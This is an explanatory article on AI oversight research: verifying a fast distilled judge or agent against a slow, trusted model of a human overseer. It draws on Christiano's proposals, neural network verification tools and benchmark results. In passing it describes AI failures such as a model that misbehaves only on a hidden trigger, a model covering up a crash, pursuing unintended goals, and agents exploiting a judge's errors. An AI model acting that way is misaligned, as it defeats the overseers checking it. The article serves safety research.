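# Distilling a slow, trusted model of an overseer into a fast model for use at runtime

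## The proposal and the terms it needs

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and needs less compute to run. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the student's outputs match the teacher's.

AI safety researchers see a use for distillation when an overseer takes far too long to consult each time an AI system acts. The overseer is a person, team or process that can reliably say whether the system's output is acceptable. Developers could build a model of the overseer's judgement, accept that this model is also slow, and use it to train a second model that is fast enough to deploy. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested a strict form of this idea, in which a proof would link the fast model to the slow one.

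The slow model is a learned or computed model of the overseer that developers trust to be right but that takes too much computation to run on every decision. The fast model needs less computation and is used at runtime, the period when the system is in use and must answer at once.

### Why slowness is affordable only in training

A trustworthy overseer may well be slow. A careful reviewer needs minutes to read a proposed action and think through its consequences, and a process that splits the question among copies of a language model may make thousands of model calls before it returns a verdict. To give an idea of the proportions with invented figures, suppose one slow judgement takes two minutes and costs $2, training needs 200,000 judgements, and the deployed system makes 50 million decisions a day.

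| Use | Number of judgements | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model in training | 200,000 | $2 | $400,000, once |
| Slow model at runtime | 50 million a day | $2 | $100 million a day |
| Fast model at runtime | 50 million a day | $0.0002 | $10,000 a day |

Even if the slow model were ten times as expensive, the training bill would be only $4 million, roughly what the original slow model would cost for an hour at runtime. Using the slow model at runtime would also delay each decision by two minutes. Running more copies wouldn't shorten that delay, because each decision has to wait for its own verdict, but a thousand copies working in parallel could finish the training judgements in under seven hours.

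In a compromise called deferral, the fast model passes uncertain cases to the slow model or to a person at runtime. Deferring 1% of decisions in this example would cost $1 million a day and delay half a million decisions by two minutes each. That delay is acceptable for a loan application but not for a car that needs to brake.

The budget includes only the judgements needed for training. Proving something about the fast model may take many more, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected early on.

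### Christiano's argument of 2018

Christiano worried about catastrophes, meaning outputs so bad that even one is unacceptable. He discussed several ways to rule them out, including adversarial training and verification. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a model meets a specification on every input in a stated set. A successful verification produces a certificate, a record that other people can check.

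Verification faced two obstacles. The first was that proving anything about a large model is extremely hard. Christiano thought this might become feasible if developers trained the model with verification in mind and tried to prove only an easy property that it satisfied with slack, meaning a margin to spare. The second seemed to him, at first sight, more likely to rule out verification, because nobody knows how to write a specification for acceptable behaviour in general. A specification is a rule, defined on every input and output, for what counts as correct or acceptable.

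The natural substitute is the overseer, who can tell good outputs from bad. But a person or committee is a physical process, which a proof can't use as a specification. A verifier has to reason about inputs that nobody has ever seen, often very many of them at once. A human overseer has no verdict on a case until she sees it, and she might judge the same case differently at another time. So developers would have to learn a model of her judgement, a function they can write down and evaluate on any input, and use that function as the specification.

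Christiano granted that this only shifts the problem to the learned model, which may itself be wrong. But he thought this made the problem somewhat easier, because the learned model is not used at runtime and can therefore be much slower than anything developers would deploy. Verification could then turn "a very slow reliable model into a fast reliable model".

The argument depends heavily on the slow model being reliable. A certificate would establish that the slow model approves the fast model's output on every input in the set, so a fast model could pass by producing a strange output that the slow model wrongly approves. Verification doesn't make the slow model trustworthy. Christiano hoped that amplification might, by letting a person or model use many copies of an existing model to form a stronger, slower overseer. He described the whole approach as one of three partial answers to the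 specification problem, none of them satisfactory alone.

### A formal setting

In May 2016, Christiano had already described a setting for this kind of problem, in which an agent interacts with an environment over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward r between 0 and 1 and a transcript τ of the agent's observations and actions. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case where a transcript contains one input and the label the agent gave it.

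An oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. During training, the agent's developers may ask it about any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones, so this work can begin before the agent has any contact with the real world. They may not consult the oracle at runtime, because Christiano pictured it as a quality-assurance analyst, and there is no time to wait for an analyst while the agent is acting. For powerful systems, whose catastrophic actions might look inoffensive to a person, he wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the agent under training. The slow model in the 2018 argument would stand in for this oracle.

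Success is measured by the probability that even one catastrophic transcript occurs in real use, and by the total reward given that none occurs. The reward is compared with that of the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. In the batch version of the setting, which is the closest to distillation, the agent finishes training before real use begins, and catastrophes during training carry no penalty.

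With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could solve the problem by running the agent in every possible environment. Whenever they found a catastrophic transcript, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano showed that this process converges if the agent is a competent learner. But there are too many possible environments to check. Even if an environment sends the agent only thirty yes-or-no observations, there are about a billion possible sequences, and at two minutes a judgement, a single copy of the slow model would need some 4,000 years to go through them. Adversarial training instead uses a second agent to look for likely failures, so it may miss some. Verification would aim to cover all of the cases by proof, without checking each one individually.

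The setting also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophic transcripts whatever the environment does, which Shah called a fairly strong assumption. Suppose that the environment can do anything computable and that the oracle judges only what the agent observes. Then for any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe. A self-driving car on a collapsing bridge is a simple example. Either the environment must be limited in what it can do, or the oracle must judge the agent's actions by whether they were knowably going to cause harm.

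Christiano's description of the oracle leans towards the latter. He wanted it to flag a transcript only when the agent had made a catastrophically bad decision on observations that it could reasonably have been expected to handle. This is hard for a slow model to learn, because it must capture both which transcripts ended badly and the overseer's sense of what the agent could have known at the time.

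### A fast judge or a fast agent

"Fast model" can mean a quick copy of the overseer's judgement, which takes an input and a proposed output and classifies the output as acceptable or not. The term can also mean a quick agent, which takes the input and produces an output that the overseer would accept.

Let S(x, y) be the slow model's verdict on output y for input x. A perfect fast judge J gives the same verdict as S on every pair (x, y). For safety, it is enough that J rejects every pair that S rejects, so J may also reject some pairs that S accepts. For every x in the stated set, a fast agent A must produce an output A(x) such that S accepts the pair (x, A(x)).

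The agent's task can be much easier than the judge's, because the agent can stay well inside the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs without learning its shape, while the judge must roughly locate that boundary across all the outputs anyone might submit. Fidelity in the ordinary sense applies only to the judge, because the agent does not imitate the slow model. A judge that rejects everything and an agent that does nothing (if doing nothing is acceptable) trivially meet their safety conditions, which is why Christiano's setting has a second measure, for reward.

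Developers can also build an agent from a judge by having a generator propose outputs and a fast judge filter them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, from the safety group Redwood Research, used this arrangement on a deliberately small problem. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the project, explained in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022) that the generator was given three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth without introducing any new injury. The judge was a classifier that rejected sentences that broke this rule. With a safe fallback for when every proposal fails, such a pair meets the agent's condition as long as the judge meets its own weaker one.

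In 2018, Christiano said he wanted an agent that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. His plan for repeated amplification also needed a trusted model of the overseer at each round, and that model is closer to a judge than to an agent.

### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set. For the fast agent, this means that S accepts (x, A(x)) for every x in the set. An average-case guarantee limits the rate of errors on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For the fast agent, this means that S rejects (x, A(x)) with probability at most ε when x comes from that distribution. Neither guarantee covers inputs outside its set or distribution.

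Redwood's experiment shows how much a filter's reliability on ordinary inputs can differ from its reliability under deliberate attack. On ordinary story prompts, about 0.003% of filtered completions contained a new injury. Yet people who searched for a failure, using a tool that suggested rewordings, found one in 26 minutes on average, up from 13 minutes before adversarial training.

An average-case guarantee is weaker still when the system makes far more decisions in use than it made in training. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quantifies this. Suppose the model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, independently of the other steps, and every value of p seems equally likely before training. After m acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable step among the next n is n / (m + n + 1), which is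 low only when n is much smaller than m.

The budget above has the opposite proportions, with 200,000 clean judgements in training and 50 million decisions a day. The probability of a failure on the first day is 99.6%. The risk reaches 1% after about 2,000 decisions, which take the system less than four seconds. A slow model is practical because training needs far fewer judgements than runtime, but that same gap makes a clean training record poor evidence of reliability at runtime. Someone with good independent reasons to think p is close to 1 could start from a more favourable prior. However, the calculation assumes that deployment looks just like training, and Hubinger notes that an average-case guarantee no longer holds when the two differ.

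Worst-case guarantees are so demanding that Christiano wanted them only for malign failures, in which the system still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly in a novel situation it cannot handle. It may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit the failure like a security flaw in ordinary software. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but he had some hope of eliminating malign ones.

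He also gave an example where the distinction breaks down. A system predicts a person's preferences, then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will tend to find the places where the prediction is wrong, and an innocent error in the predictor will lead the system to pursue the wrong thing competently. A fast agent that optimises hard for a slow model's approval could exploit the slow model's mistakes in the same way. Christiano hoped to aim for corrigible behaviour, in which the system leaves people able to correct it, instead of the best possible behaviour, but he called this hope highly speculative.

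### The revision of 2019

Christiano published an update to the 2018 essay in January 2019 with a new target, that the model always behave "acceptably". Honest mistakes count as acceptable, even a tragic one such as a self-driving car's crash, but deliberately covering up the crash does not. Hubinger quotes Christiano's two conditions for the concept. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard problem much harder. For example, a chess program must avoid murdering its opponent, and following that rule gets no harder as the program improves at chess.

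The 2018 version had listed adversarial training, verification and transparency (looking inside a model to see how it works) side by side, but the revision relied mainly on adversarial training, with transparency as an aid. It also divided the work into detecting unacceptable behaviour and generating inputs that trigger it. Christiano considered detection easier. To show how hard generation can be, he imagined a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. No adversary could construct such an input in training, though the factors might well appear in the world later.

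His remedy was to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it. The adversary could offer a description such as "an input that contains the factors", called a pseudo-input, and the model would be penalized if it would behave unacceptably on such an input. Some limit on these descriptions is necessary, because an adversary free to posit any inputs that make the model try to kill everyone would always win. An early version of this idea appeared in the 2018 essay, which treated verification as a way to widen the range of attacks open to an adversary. The revised scheme still uses a slow model of the overseer as the detector, but the detector's job is harder because it must now judge how a model would behave in a situation that is described only in outline.

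The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has since moved further from proof. It plans to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, one that stays accurate under adversarial pressure, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. A fast model trained this way would come with an estimated rate of catastrophe instead of a certificate that it will never cause one.

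## How a verifier would check the fast model against the slow one

Developers can compare the fast model with the slow one using a verifier, a program that attempts the kind of proof Christiano had in mind. They must first decide which relation between the two models the verifier should try to prove.

### Three properties

Learned judges usually compute a numerical score and accept an output when the score reaches a threshold. Let s(x, y) be the slow model's score for output y on input x, let j(x, y) be the fast judge's score, and let t be the threshold. A verifier could try to prove any of three properties, listed below from strongest to weakest.

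- Equality: j(x, y) = s(x, y) for every pair in the set.
- Bounded error: |j(x, y) − s(x, y)| ≤ ε for every pair, where ε is a fixed tolerance.
- One-sided safety: s(x, y) ≥ t for every pair that the fast judge accepts. For a fast agent A, the condition is s(x, A(x)) ≥ t for every input x.

Equality is the special case of bounded error where ε = 0. Bounded error implies one-sided safety if developers also raise the fast judge's threshold, so that it accepts a pair only when j(x, y) ≥ t + ε. Every pair it accepts then has a slow score of at least t. If the threshold stayed at t, the fast judge could accept a pair that the slow model scores just below t.

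A verifier can almost never show that the two models are equal, because a small network generally can't compute the same function as a large one. Even pruning, which removes some of a network's neurons or connections, changes its behaviour. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) consider it typically impossible to prove that a pruned network classifies every input in a large part of the input space as the original does.

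One-sided safety can still hold, because it restricts errors in only one direction. A fast judge may reject acceptable outputs (false alarms), which only makes the system somewhat less useful, but it must never accept an unacceptable one (a miss). Developers have to measure false alarms separately, since a proof of one-sided safety does not limit them.

Researchers already verify small text classifiers in this one-sided way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with two of them, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. For each sentence that a classifier should catch, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They treated these lists as points and drew the smallest box around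 them. The verifier must prove that the classifier catches every point in the box, and it checks nothing about sentences that the classifier should let through. The proof covers only the small classifier, so a rewording that the language model places outside the box has no guarantee.

All three properties fail if a single input violates them. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, call this too strict for compressed networks, because it would reject a network that exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of inputs as well as one that exceeds it on 10%. They instead require bounded error on at least a fraction γ of the input set, measured by volume. That may be suitable for choosing between two compressed image classifiers, but it is a poor fit for catastrophes, because the dangerous inputs may occupy a tiny volume and an attacker would look for them.

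### Bounding and splitting

In the verification competitions, a task consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The input set is usually a box, meaning a range for each input. The verifier computes bounds on each neuron's output over the whole box, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the final output. If every output within those bounds meets the condition, the condition holds for the whole box. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the box and tries again on each part.

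A toy example with three neurons shows the steps. Suppose that a single number x between 0 and 2 describes each case. The neurons are ReLUs, a common type that passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. The slow model has two neurons and the fast model has one:

s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

f(x) = ReLU(0.5x)

The slow score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The fast score rises more gradually and reaches 1 only at x = 2. With a threshold of 0.75, the slow model accepts cases from x = 0.75 upwards and the fast model accepts cases from x = 1.5 upwards. The fast model therefore gives false alarms between those points but has no misses.

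To prove there are no misses, the verifier can bound the difference d(x) = s(x) − f(x) and show that it is never negative. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Over the whole box, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, while ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(0.5x) each lie between 0 and 1. So d(x) is at least 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and at most 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid but too loose to prove this, because they combine values that never occur together. For example, the lower bound combines ReLU(x) = 0, which occurs only at x = 0, with ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which occurs only at x = 2.

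A better method tracks how each neuron depends on x. The inputs to ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.5x) are never negative in this box, so these neurons output exactly x and 0.5x. Only ReLU(x − 1) is unstable, meaning its input can have either sign. The difference d(x) is therefore 0.5x − ReLU(x − 1), which must lie between −1 and 1. This range still doesn't rule out a miss, so the verifier splits the box at x = 1. In the left half, the unstable neuron outputs 0 and d(x) = 0.5x. In the right half, it outputs x − 1 and d(x) = 1 − 0.5x. In both halves, d(x) lies between 0 and 0.5.

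The two halves, with their bounds, form a certificate of bounded error with ε = 0.5. The certificate also establishes one-sided safety at every threshold, because the fast score never exceeds the slow one. Bounded error alone would have been little use here, because raising the fast model's threshold by 0.5, from 0.75 to 1.25, would put it above every score the fast model can give. If the developers had asked for ε = 0.4, the verifier would have returned the counterexample x = 1, where the slow score is 1 and the fast score is 0.5.

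Competitive verifiers apply the same idea to networks with thousands of neurons or more. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent before splitting the problem into cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, also describe PyRAT, which splits the input box for small networks. For larger networks it splits on the neurons, handling the cases where an unstable neuron is on or off separately. Several tools begin with a quick search for a counterexample, since finding one makes the bounding unnecessary. A verifier can run out of time and leave the property undecided.

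Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that a property holds is harder to check. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce a proof that another program could check, although its organisers name this as a longer-term goal. Accepting a positive result therefore often means trusting the verifier's code. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one.

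Rounding also causes difficulty, because many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, while computers run them in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues note that earlier competitions tolerated small violations when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs and no longer let a borderline counterexample overturn another tool's proof. A fast model avoids most of this trouble if it meets its requirement by a margin larger than the rounding error.

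### Analysing two networks together

Equivalence verification compares two networks, and a simple way to do it is to merge them into one. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) feed the same input to a large and a small network, pad the shallower one with layers that pass values through unchanged, and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. An ordinary verifier can then bound the merged network's output. If the bound is ε, they call the two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε, which means the same thing as bounded error.

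They used this to check 27 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They compressed each one from six layers of 50 neurons to two layers of 10, computed ε, and widened the region of unsafe outputs by ε. If the small network stayed out of the widened region, the large one had to be safe. This settled 18 of the 27 cases, all with an ε of at most 0.0254. Six others were also safe, but the method couldn't show it because their ε was 0.0369 or more. The last three were unsafe, which also couldn't be shown from the small networks.

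Christiano's proposal would use the same reasoning in the opposite direction. If the slow model meets a requirement by a margin greater than ε, then a fast model that differs from it by at most ε also meets the requirement. If the margin is smaller, the fast model might not meet it.

Merged networks tend to give loose bounds because the verifier bounds the two halves separately, without accounting for their shared input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1 in the slow model and by 0.9 in the fast one, and the input lies between 0 and 10. The slow layer's output then lies between 0 and 10 and the fast layer's between 0 and 9, so separate bounds put the difference anywhere from −9 to 10. The difference is actually 0.1 times the input, so it lies between 0 and 1.

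Differential verification avoids this by bounding the difference itself at every layer. Paulsen (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, developed an early tool of this kind to find out how faithfully a compressed network mimics its original. VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built in 2024, tracks three things in step, namely the range of each network's values and the range of their difference. Suppose a layer of the slow model turns u into Wu + b, while the matching layer of the fast model turns v into W′v + b′. The new difference is

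(Wu + b) − (W′v + b′) = W(u − v) + (W − W′)v + (b − b′).

The layer rescales the old difference and adds a term that is small if the two sets of weights are similar. At the input, u − v is zero. For each pair of matching ReLUs, VeryDiff distinguishes nine cases, depending on whether each neuron is always on, always off or unstable. It expresses the difference without further approximation in six cases and approximates it in the other three. When the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input box in half.

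Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks and their pruned versions, some of which had received further training. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, which had to treat each pair as one merged network.

| Networks | Tool | Pairs and input sets proved equivalent | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 |
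| Handwritten digits | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 |
| Handwritten digits | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 |
| Particle physics, confident cases only | VeryDiff | 77 | not compared |
| Particle physics, confident cases only | α,β-CROWN | 18 | not compared |

On the collision-avoidance tasks that both tools solved, VeryDiff was a median of about 15 times faster. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit classifiers, probably because it has stronger attack methods. Developers could reasonably use α,β-CROWN to look for failures and VeryDiff to prove that none remain.

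The particle physics rows concern a property close to one-sided safety. Wherever the original network gives a class a probability of at least δ, the pruned network must choose the same class. Elsewhere, it may choose any class. This restriction makes the difference bound useful. A class with a probability of at least δ must have a raw score that leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or about 2.2 when δ = 0.9. If each of the pruned network's raw scores differs from the original's by less than half that lead, or about 1.1, both networks must choose the same class. When Teuber and colleagues required agreement everywhere, there was no guaranteed lead, and tracking the difference slowed the verifier down without any benefit. A fast judge could have a similar guarantee that it rejects everything the slow model confidently rejects. For three of the particle physics networks, however, both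 tools could prove agreement only at δ = 0.9999999, a very weak guarantee because it covers only inputs on which the original is almost certain.

A student trained from scratch is harder to check than a pruned copy, because its weights needn't resemble the teacher's and its layers may not correspond to the teacher's. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, handle such pairs by sending whole sets of inputs through one network and then the other. Whenever a neuron is active for only some inputs in a set, the method splits the set, until both networks are linear on every piece and a solver can compare them directly. The number of pieces can grow exponentially. The first version took about 15 hours on nine benchmark tasks, which led them to add approximations.

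To check a fast agent, the verifier feeds the agent's output into the slow model and bounds the resulting score over all inputs. Ladner and colleagues include two benchmarks with this structure. In one, a network generates road images showing a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second learned network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the request. In the other, a network proposes settings for an electricity grid, and further layers calculate how badly the proposal violates the grid's physical and operating limits. The first benchmark is closer to Christiano's proposal because its specification is a learned model, which may be wrong.

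These methods work from the weights of both networks instead of collecting the slow model's verdicts case by case, so the slow model can't be an outside service that only answers queries.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Verification fits into training as a loop.

1. Train the fast model on the slow model's judgements of a sample of cases.
2. Run the verifier over the whole input set.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add that case and the slow model's verdict to the training data, then train again.
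4. If it proves the property, stop training and deploy exactly that model.

In the toy example, suppose the first round of training gives f(x) = ReLU(0.6x), and the training cases were x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The fast scores are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, against slow scores of 0.5, 1 and 1. The fast model never scores too high on the training data, but in the right half of the box the difference is now 1 − 0.6x, which falls to −0.2 at x = 2. The verifier returns that point, where the fast score is 1.2 and the slow score is 1. If the developers add it to the data and penalise scores that are too high, the slope must fall to 0.5 or less, and the earlier proof applies.

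Adversarial training uses the same loop with an attacker in place of the verifier, so at best it ends with the attacker finding no counterexample. The verifier's loop can end with a proof, but it may not, because retraining may fix one case and break another. Any change to the weights also invalidates earlier certificates. If the verifier times out, the developers can give it more time, have it check a weaker property, or restrict the fast model to a smaller set of inputs and defer everything else.

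They can also choose a student that is easier to verify. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) uses distillation for this purpose, treating verifiability as a requirement for deployed networks, alongside low computation and energy use. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) train the student so that a verifier can prove tighter bounds on how much the student and teacher disagree.

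### Attacks and certificates

Christiano's 2018 essay describes verification as the dual of adversarial training. The attacker's problem (the primal) is to find an input on which the system behaves badly, and the dual is to prove that no such input exists. The simplest proof lists every input and shows that the system handles each one well. This list is exponentially long, which corresponds to how hard the attacker's search is.

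He suggested a proof method that makes the attacker's job easier by allowing extra moves that no real input could produce. If the attacker still can't win, the system is safe against real inputs too. With well-chosen extra moves, the proof can be much shorter than the list.

In the toy example, f(x) = ReLU(0.5x), and a real attacker can choose only x. The attacker wins if d(x) = 0.5x − ReLU(x − 1) is negative. Suppose the attacker can also replace the unstable neuron's output with any number h between 0 and x/2. The neuron's real output always lies in that range, so every real attack is still available, along with many that the real network doesn't allow. But 0.5x − h can't be negative, because h is at most 0.5x. This proves, without any splitting, that there are no misses anywhere in the box.

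If the verifier lets h be any number from 0 to 1 regardless of x, it has to allow for x = 0 and h = 1, which gives a difference of −1. No real input produces that pair, so the failure is spurious. This is why the bound of −1 to 1 was inconclusive before the split. Splitting the box rules out some of these impossible pairs, but it makes the certificate longer.

Christiano listed several proof systems that fit this description. In proofs based on linear programming, the attacker may attack a particular extension of the model, much as with h above. In sum-of-squares proofs, which use polynomial inequalities, the attacker may offer a "pseudodistribution", an object that passes certain tests for being a probability distribution over attacks but need not be one. He also thought the approach might reduce the need for a specification. Developers could extend a catastrophe checker to judge imaginary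 attacks too, and train an adversary against it. He noted that a failed attack would then have a subtle statistical meaning instead of providing a conventional certificate.

Lamb and colleagues bound the largest difference in confidence between a student and its teacher on any image within a small distance of a given one. An attack that adjusts the image step by step to increase the difference gives a lower bound, because an actual image produces the difference it finds. A relaxation that replaces the neurons with linear bounds gives an upper bound. In one of their examples, teacher and student both recognise a handwritten 3, but after a slight change to the image the teacher still classifies it as a 3 while the student classifies it as an 8.

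### What current verifiers can handle

The competitions give a fairly good picture of the state of the art. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

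These totals depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Each benchmark normally gets about six hours in total, so most tasks have limits of seconds or minutes. Designers also often simplify their networks to suit the tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, the networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier, but its benchmark has only 18 tasks. Each task covers small changes to a single photograph, and some cover changes to only one pixel.

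Proofs that cover a wide range of inputs mostly concern networks with few inputs.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state in a bounded space |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Large regions of flight situations |
| Text filters | 4,000 | 30 | Boxes around rewordings of a sentence |
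| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of 1/255 in each colour value of an image |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes to selected pixels, or to all of them |

The vision transformers are the most relevant to judging text, because language models use the same basic architecture. But these vision transformers are small by design, with two or three narrow layers, and they use an easier-to-analyse substitute for one standard component. A language model used as a judge typically has billions of parameters.

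Networks trained to be verifiable can still be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained this way, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. It timed out on 5% of all tasks and on 14% of those for the worst network, even though each task covered only tiny changes to one image.

Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not describe a property involving several networks, so researchers had to merge the networks first. The new version allows several networks in one query, and every main benchmark now uses it. A verifier could therefore take the slow model and the fast one in the same query, but it would still have to analyse both, and the slow one is likely to be much larger.

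## Where a trustworthy slow model could come from

All of these proofs compare the fast model with the slow one, so they cannot detect a mistake that the fast model copies from the slow one. Engineers have found flaws even in a lookup table that served as the trusted reference for aircraft collision avoidance, and a learned model of a person's judgement is much harder to inspect than a table.

### What trust would require

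People can label only a tiny fraction of the inputs a verifier covers. The slow model therefore has to be right about cases nobody has looked at, but a good score on a labelled test set is only evidence that it is right on average. As with the fast judge, wrongly approving an output is far worse than wrongly rejecting one.

Training makes the requirement stricter, because it searches for outputs that the slow model scores highly. Suppose the slow model wrongly approves one unacceptable output in 10,000. If auditors test it on 1,000 unacceptable outputs chosen at random, they have a 90% chance of finding no mistake. But an optimiser that tries 50,000 such outputs has a 99% chance of finding at least one that the slow model approves. The optimiser keeps whatever scores well, so rare mistakes in the slow model can become common in the fast agent's behaviour.

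### Errors that more time can fix

A slow model can use its extra time to reason further. For example, a reviewer who skims a software change may miss that two harmless-looking edits together switch off a security log. A slow model could catch this by tracing each edit's effects.

Extra time also reduces noise. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of 11 attempts is right 92% of the time. But if the judge has learned the wrong rule for some kind of case and is right only 30% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 8%. More time also doesn't help much if the people who labelled the training data shared a false belief, or if the judge lacks a fact it can't look up.

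Blind spots are especially likely when the judge and the system it judges come from the same model. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues trained oracles from models with a built-in fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models given secret words. An oracle with more time to think would presumably still start from the same distorted model.

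### Building the overseer in rounds

Christiano proposed getting a better overseer through iterated distillation and amplification, which resembles how DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. A neural network suggested promising moves, a slow search used the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. The improved network made the next search stronger.

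In Christiano's version, a person directs the slow step. Developers first train a model to imitate the person on some job, such as being a personal assistant. The person then does the job with many copies of the model, asking one to find a time for a meeting and another to balance a budget. The person and the copies together are slower than a single copy but should make better decisions. Developers then train a new model to reproduce those decisions quickly, give the person copies of that model, and repeat the process.

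Distilling after every round keeps the number of model calls manageable. If each overseer asks 100 questions and each assistant answers by asking 100 more, three levels take a million calls. With distillation, each new overseer makes only 100 calls to a fast model distilled from the earlier levels.

Ordinary distillation gives at best an average-case guarantee. Christiano's 2018 essay suggested using verification in each round instead:

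1. Obtain a trusted model of the person, or of some other small starting process.
2. Write a program in which this model consults many copies of the current fast model, and use the program as the specification.
3. Train a new fast model and verify it against the program.
4. Use the verified model as the assistant in the next, stronger overseer.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses iterated amplification separately on outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). Verification in each round would help with inner alignment. Outer alignment still depends on the trusted starting model and on whether the way the person divides up questions leads to good answers.

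### The first step

The chain needs a starting model that developers can trust without a previous round to check it against. Christiano made three suggestions and considered them all plausible.

One approach was to restrict the range of questions. A model that only has to judge whether a short calculation is correct has far fewer possible inputs than one that judges business plans. Later overseers would then have to build their harder judgements from these simple ones.

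Developers could also start with weaker models, for which worst-case guarantees are more feasible. Current verifiers suit this approach because they work best on small networks with few inputs. However, a model weak enough to verify may not be capable enough to help people judge better.

Christiano's last suggestion was to start from an explicit, simple core of reasoning instead of a human. Developers could write this core down, so they would not need to learn a model of a person. He did not say what the core would contain, and it would somehow have to lead to judgements about what people find acceptable.

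### How errors build up

Let e_k be the largest possible error of the fast model after k rounds. Each overseer relies on answers from the previous fast model, and its own verdict magnifies their errors by at most some factor L. Each round also adds a new error of at most ε, which covers both the overseer's mistakes in combining answers and any difference between the overseer and its distilled copy. Then

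e_k ≤ L·e_{k−1} + ε.

If the first model's error is also at most ε, this gives

e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1}).

The table shows this limit for ε = 0.001, with errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Magnification L | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.031 | no useful limit |
| 10 | 0.111 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

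Each error can be either a difference in score or the probability of a wrong answer. An overseer that asks ten questions and needs all ten answers to be correct has L = 10, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep its failure rate below 1% after five rounds, ε would have to be below about one in a million.

Overseers can reduce L by cross-checking the answers of several assistants. If three assistants err independently, each with probability 0.001, the majority answer is wrong about three times in a million. If they share one error in ten, it is wrong about 100 times in a million. Copies of one network share nearly all of their errors, except those caused by randomness in how they generate answers.

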